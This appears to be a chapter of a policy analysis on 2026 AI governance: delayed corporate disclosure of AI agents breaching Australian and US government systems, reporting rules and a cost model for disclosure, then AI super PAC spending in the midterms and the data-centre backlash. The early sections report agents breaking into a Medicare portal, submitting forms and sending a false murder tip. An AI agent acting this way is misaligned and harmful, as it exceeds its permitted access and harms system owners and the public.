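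Anthropic also had reasons to check its facts before speaking. It was still in court over the Pentagon's supply chain designation, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon in that dispute, co-chaired the task force. Later in October, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its public statements on AI policy might lead government bodies to target it selectively, with investigations or visa action against its staff (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). But a company can send a short notice on the first day and a full account later, so the need for careful review does not justify much delay.

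### Deadlines that did not apply

OpenAI and Anthropic probably missed no legal deadline. Officials in both countries were enforcing an expectation that they had not yet written into law.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian ransomware law | Ransom payments | 72 hours | In force since May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
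| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving a model | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Voluntary |
| Australia's November plan | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | "Rapidly", with no number yet | Legislation planned for 2027 |
| White House task force | Incidents involving a company's models | "Immediately" | No stated penalty |

The Australian ransomware rule (summarised in Protiviti, 2026) applies to organisations that pay an extortionist, not to a company whose software broke into someone else's system. SB 53 is more relevant, but it defines critical incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so an agent that copied files from a statistics portal would probably not count. The Australian plan would fill this gap by covering misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions,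 whether or not anyone gets hurt.

The White House demand has the least legal force of the five, despite its language. The task force cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently the voluntary accord of 29 September, and did not explain what would happen to a company that kept quiet.

The Federal Trade Commission could act even without a reporting law. It can sue companies for deceiving the public, and leaving out important facts can count as deception, so a company that advertises its safety record while withholding known incidents could face a penalty. The commission has reportedly been investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is another of the task force's co-chairs.

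### Harm, delay or manner

Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor. His sharpest criticism of OpenAI was about the delay. Yet most of his government's proposals, such as security controls, independent checks and criminal liability, are meant to stop agents from breaking into systems. Only the notification rule addresses late disclosure. If OpenAI had emailed the right person on 12 August, Albanese would have had less to criticize, but he would still have had the first known breach of this kind and an unfinished plan to regulate AI.

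Delay can also be a harm in itself. While OpenAI did not disclose its finding, Services Australia was running a website with a weakness it did not know about, and anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. In this respect, OpenAI's silence was conduct as well as posture. The State Department had nothing to repair after the visa applications, so the delay did it little harm, but detectives could have wasted time on the false murder tip.

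The way the companies disclosed the incidents seems to have worsened the backlash without determining the outcome. OpenAI's choice of inbox delayed its message by about a day and a half, and the agency took longer than that to pass it upwards. Amodei's silence at dinner gave officials something to resent. But the task force's demand applied to every AI company, and the Australian standards would cover every frontier company that wants to operate there (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)). A government punishing one firm for its conduct would be unlikely to include its rivals. OpenAI's apology in September did not prevent the plans of November, but this is weak evidence because an apology can't undo a delay.

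### Whether telling pays

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, so the company made them public months later, as it did with the Medicare breach. Publishing a list in instalments also gives reporters a new story each time.

In the short run, disclosure clearly increased the political backlash. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, so if the company had kept quiet, there might have been no UN speech and no review. The White House issued its demand within about a day of Anthropic's call. Other companies might conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

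Whether it is safer depends on the chance that someone else reveals the incident. Let T be the political cost of reporting, S the extra cost of being caught hiding it, and r the chance of being caught. Staying silent costs r(T + S) on average, so reporting is cheaper when

r > T / (T + S)

If the harm to a company from reporting an incident (T) is 10 and the extra harm from being caught concealing it (S) is 20, both invented figures, the company should report when it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in three. If a law with large fines raises S to 90, the threshold falls to one in ten. The chance of exposure must have looked fairly low in the Medicare case, because nobody in Canberra had noticed the breach. OpenAI reported it anyway, perhaps because its employees might have talked, or because it thought it should. But by waiting, it suffered the harm from reporting and some of the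 harm from concealment.

A vague disclosure can do a company more harm than a full one. Anthropic published its own report late on Friday 9 October without naming the systems involved, but the State Department and the Philadelphia police described their incidents themselves. The next day's headline, "Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites" (Moon 2026), sounded much more alarming than the State Department's account of forms sent through a public page. The headline and the department's account may not refer to the same incident, but readers could not easily tell because Anthropic had not named the systems.

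Fines alone would not deter companies from staying silent about incidents if nobody could find out, and the company that ran an agent usually holds the records of what it did. Amodei and Senator Mark Kelly both want outside evaluators working inside the companies, which would raise the chance of discovery. The evaluators might also shorten delays like the first 54 days of the Medicare case, which no reporting deadline can reduce.

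## AI campaign money, public opinion and the 2026 US midterms

While officials complained about AI companies' warnings and late disclosures, some of the industry's richest investors were spending heavily to influence who won office. They copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which had raised a very large fund, backed friendly candidates in both parties and opposed unfriendly ones to deter others. The November 2026 midterms tested whether that method would work for AI.

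### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had also funded Fairshake, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting $100 million into it. The network had raised only $50.8 million by January's filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By November, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million. Brockman and his wife had given another $25 million, according to Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute.

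The network wants one national law that would override state AI laws, and it says it supports regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. But Newsday (2026) noted that Congress had made little progress, leaving the industry essentially unregulated at the federal level. If Congress had overridden state laws without passing its own, the companies would have had very few rules to follow.

Public First, run by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson of Oklahoma, launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants binding safety rules and, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million in two gifts and said the money could not be used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). That condition may matter less than it appears,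 because a gift that pays for public education can free other donors' money for campaigning. The nonprofit also had other large donors. It had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own.

Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly campaign against candidates. Their supporters include AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

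According to Gage's figures, groups favouring safety rules spent $44.4 million through 6 November, while the AI industry's side spent $27.9 million. Crypto's critics had no comparable fund in 2024, when crypto spent $133 million on congressional races. The AI industry's side spent about a fifth of that, so it tried Fairshake's method on a much smaller scale.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and former computer engineer. He had led the work on the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people. Leading the Future opposed his first version but accepted a modified one, which became law. It still spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary when he ran for Congress in Manhattan.

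Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that they can expect the same treatment if they push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First wanted to show that the leaders of such efforts can count on its support. It spent about $15 million supporting Bores, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Rogelberg put the total from all groups on Bores's side at $19 million.

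Bores lost on 23 June to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 39 percent to 35 with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called this one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher was already the favourite, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

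The attack may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved. This would fit Culpepper's view that attention weakens business, since the network made an obscure legislator nationally known. But Bores also received at least $15 million of help, so nobody can say how much of his rise came from voters' irritation with the attack. That help also led his opponents to call him a pawn in a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic.

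It is too early to know whether the campaign frightened other legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, won his state Senate primary the same week after criticising AI money. But Lasher had supported the same New York law as Bores and did not become a target. A cautious politician might conclude that it is safe to vote for such a bill but risky to be its best-known supporter.

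### November's results

The AI groups became much quieter after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge reported that observers thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent.

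Democrats won the midterms in a landslide. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 House seats for them and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few results outstanding. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also backed losing Republicans in close House races in Montana and North Carolina.

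Gage names 13 candidates whom the two main networks supported. The table leaves out the unnamed safe-seat winners whom Leading the Future backed.

| Network | Democrats who won | Democrats who lost | Republicans who won | Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Public First | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than their position on AI does. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost, but nine were Republicans, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047 and can now propose similar rules in Congress.

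White found that Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, also lost three of the four competitive general-election races it entered, so Leading the Future's failure was not unique to AI. Crypto did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million it spent on competitive contests went to the winning side. Its money was probably more effective when voters could not choose by party. Even so, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

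Leading the Future did not get the federal override of state AI laws it wanted. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, wrote that the election result had upended Republican plans to preempt those laws. By contrast, the crypto industry had mostly helped the party that won in 2024, and it had a stablecoin law within nine months of those elections.

### Did voters care about AI?

In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 percent of voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Researchers disagree about whether such concerns affected votes. Rogelberg reported in June that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, had asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen more than any other issue but still ranked 29th. In NBC's exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage.

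Opinion may have changed between June and November, but the questions also differed. In a ranking, people have to choose between AI and issues such as the cost of food, while the exit poll let them call AI a major factor along with other issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons. And Democrats who were angry about data centres would usually have voted for a Democrat anyway.

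Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026) saw a larger role for AI in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* and thought anger over data centres had helped shape key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim's view fits the national results better, since candidates with opposite positions on AI won or lost with their parties.

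### Data centres on the ballot

Opposition to AI is easiest to see in local politics. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans were somewhat or strongly opposed to a data centre in their area, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear power plant. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) reports the poll along with figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centres. Data Center Watch found that opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and that the number of organised opposition groups doubled to 833.

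By comparison, opponents blocked or delayed 48 projects worth over $150 billion in all of 2025, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. If the two counts used the same definitions, the quarterly rate rose about sixfold, from 12 projects to 75, though the average project was smaller. Both counts include short delays along with cancellations, so the dollar figures overstate what the industry has lost.

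Maine moved forward with a statewide ban on data centres in the spring, and a Missouri town blocked a $6 billion project after voters removed half the city council. In November, voters across ten states opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures; the exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Hashim reported that Goldman Sachs warned clients to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

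These votes are much stronger evidence of backlash than the congressional results, because voters were deciding about data centres directly. Many also imposed binding restrictions, which makes them state backlash in the fullest sense. But the measures restricted buildings, and most would not change how a company trains or tests a model.

### Executives' messages or electricity bills

The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) blames tone-deaf messaging for part of this anger. It says Altman and Amodei have alternated for years between predicting that AI will kill everyone and that it will take their jobs. Altman accused his rival of "fear-based marketing" when Amodei repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis" just after announcing a powerful new model. Axios says the companies also make customers feel threatened by telling people to get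 on board or be left behind.

The industry's talk of job losses is the part of its message most likely to have changed public opinion. Nearly two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and only 5 percent expect it to increase them, according to Stanford University's AI Index, published in April 2026. Unemployment was 4.3 percent that spring, which gave them little reason to be so sure. There were some warning signs. Platformer cites payroll data covering 4.6 million workers, which show employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs shrinking by 3.8 percent a year. But most people must have formed their expectations without losing a job to AI, whether from executives, journalists or their employers' enthusiasm.

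Warnings about AI are not enough to make people pessimistic. AI experts presumably hear them more often than anyone, yet 73 percent of them expected AI to have a positive long-term effect on jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 percent. Experts may understand the technology better, but they are also more likely to profit from it. People who expect the benefits to go to others have reason to see the same prediction as a threat.

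Electricity bills better explain the opposition to data centres. Forecasters expect household electricity rates in Virginia, which has the most data centres, to rise by up to 25 percent by 2030. Abigail Spanberger won the state's governorship in 2025 after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share", according to GZERO Media. Neighbours also complain about noise, tax breaks and lost land. Complaints about water are weaker, because people have often overstated how much the buildings use, according to Platformer. AI's demand for memory chips has also made laptops and games consoles more expensive, including for people who live far from any data centre.

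The polls give a rough lower limit on how much opposition to data centres comes from something other than dislike of AI. Even if all of the 57 percent who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits also opposed a local data centre, they would not account for 14 percentage points of the 71 percent opposition. The two polls may have sampled slightly different populations, but the true figure could be much higher, because someone who distrusts AI may still object mainly to the noise.

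The timing also favours the local explanation. Altman and Amodei were already warning about extinction in 2023, but projects ran into much more trouble in 2026, when the companies were building on a huge scale. Conciliatory promises did not obviously help. In January, Microsoft pledged to subsidise utility rates and limit water use in the communities where it built, but it offered no independent way to verify this. Ten months later, voters rejected nearly every data centre put to them. Microsoft was not necessarily behind any of those projects, so this is only weak evidence that a more conciliatory industry would also have lost.

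Two crimes in April 2026 had different motives. Someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Three days later someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and the man police arrested had written a manifesto about AI as an existential threat. The petrol bomb attack shows that extreme warnings can reach unstable people, but Altman and Amodei are not the only people who give them.

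An experiment would separate these causes better than polls can. Researchers could randomly assign people to see an executive's prediction of mass unemployment, a forecast of their own electricity bill, or neither, much as Myers and her colleagues varied a governor's response to a critical company. They could then ask everyone whether they would accept a data centre nearby and whether they wanted stricter laws on AI models. The executive's prediction might well affect views on AI laws more than views on data centres.

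### The Brookings forecast

In May 2025, technology executives were travelling with President Trump, and the House had just voted to stop states from regulating AI. That month, Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that the industry's good fortune would not last. It expected problems with AI to accumulate until the public demanded action and politicians responded, as they had with earlier technologies, and cited a survey in which 72 percent of American adults had concerns about AI.

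The predicted backlash came, and the forecast about regulation has proved accurate in the states but mostly wrong in Washington. The Senate removed the ban on state regulation, California and New York passed safety laws, and dozens of communities restricted data centres. But since then the federal government has mainly campaigned against state AI laws and made voluntary agreements with the companies. It has not reinstated Biden's executive order, whose repeal Brookings listed among the industry's gains.

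Brookings was less accurate about the causes. It emphasised privacy, biased algorithms, invented facts and cyberattacks. Cyberattacks did alarm officials in 2026, but the election campaigns were mostly about jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The forecast is also hard to refute because it gave no date and did not say how strict the regulation would be.

Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law within months requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, partly because members now have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas about companies' safety testing and their financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom. However, with 55 senators the Democrats would need at least five Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to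 override his veto. If a law does pass, the backlash will not be the only cause, because AI probably did little to win Democrats their majority.
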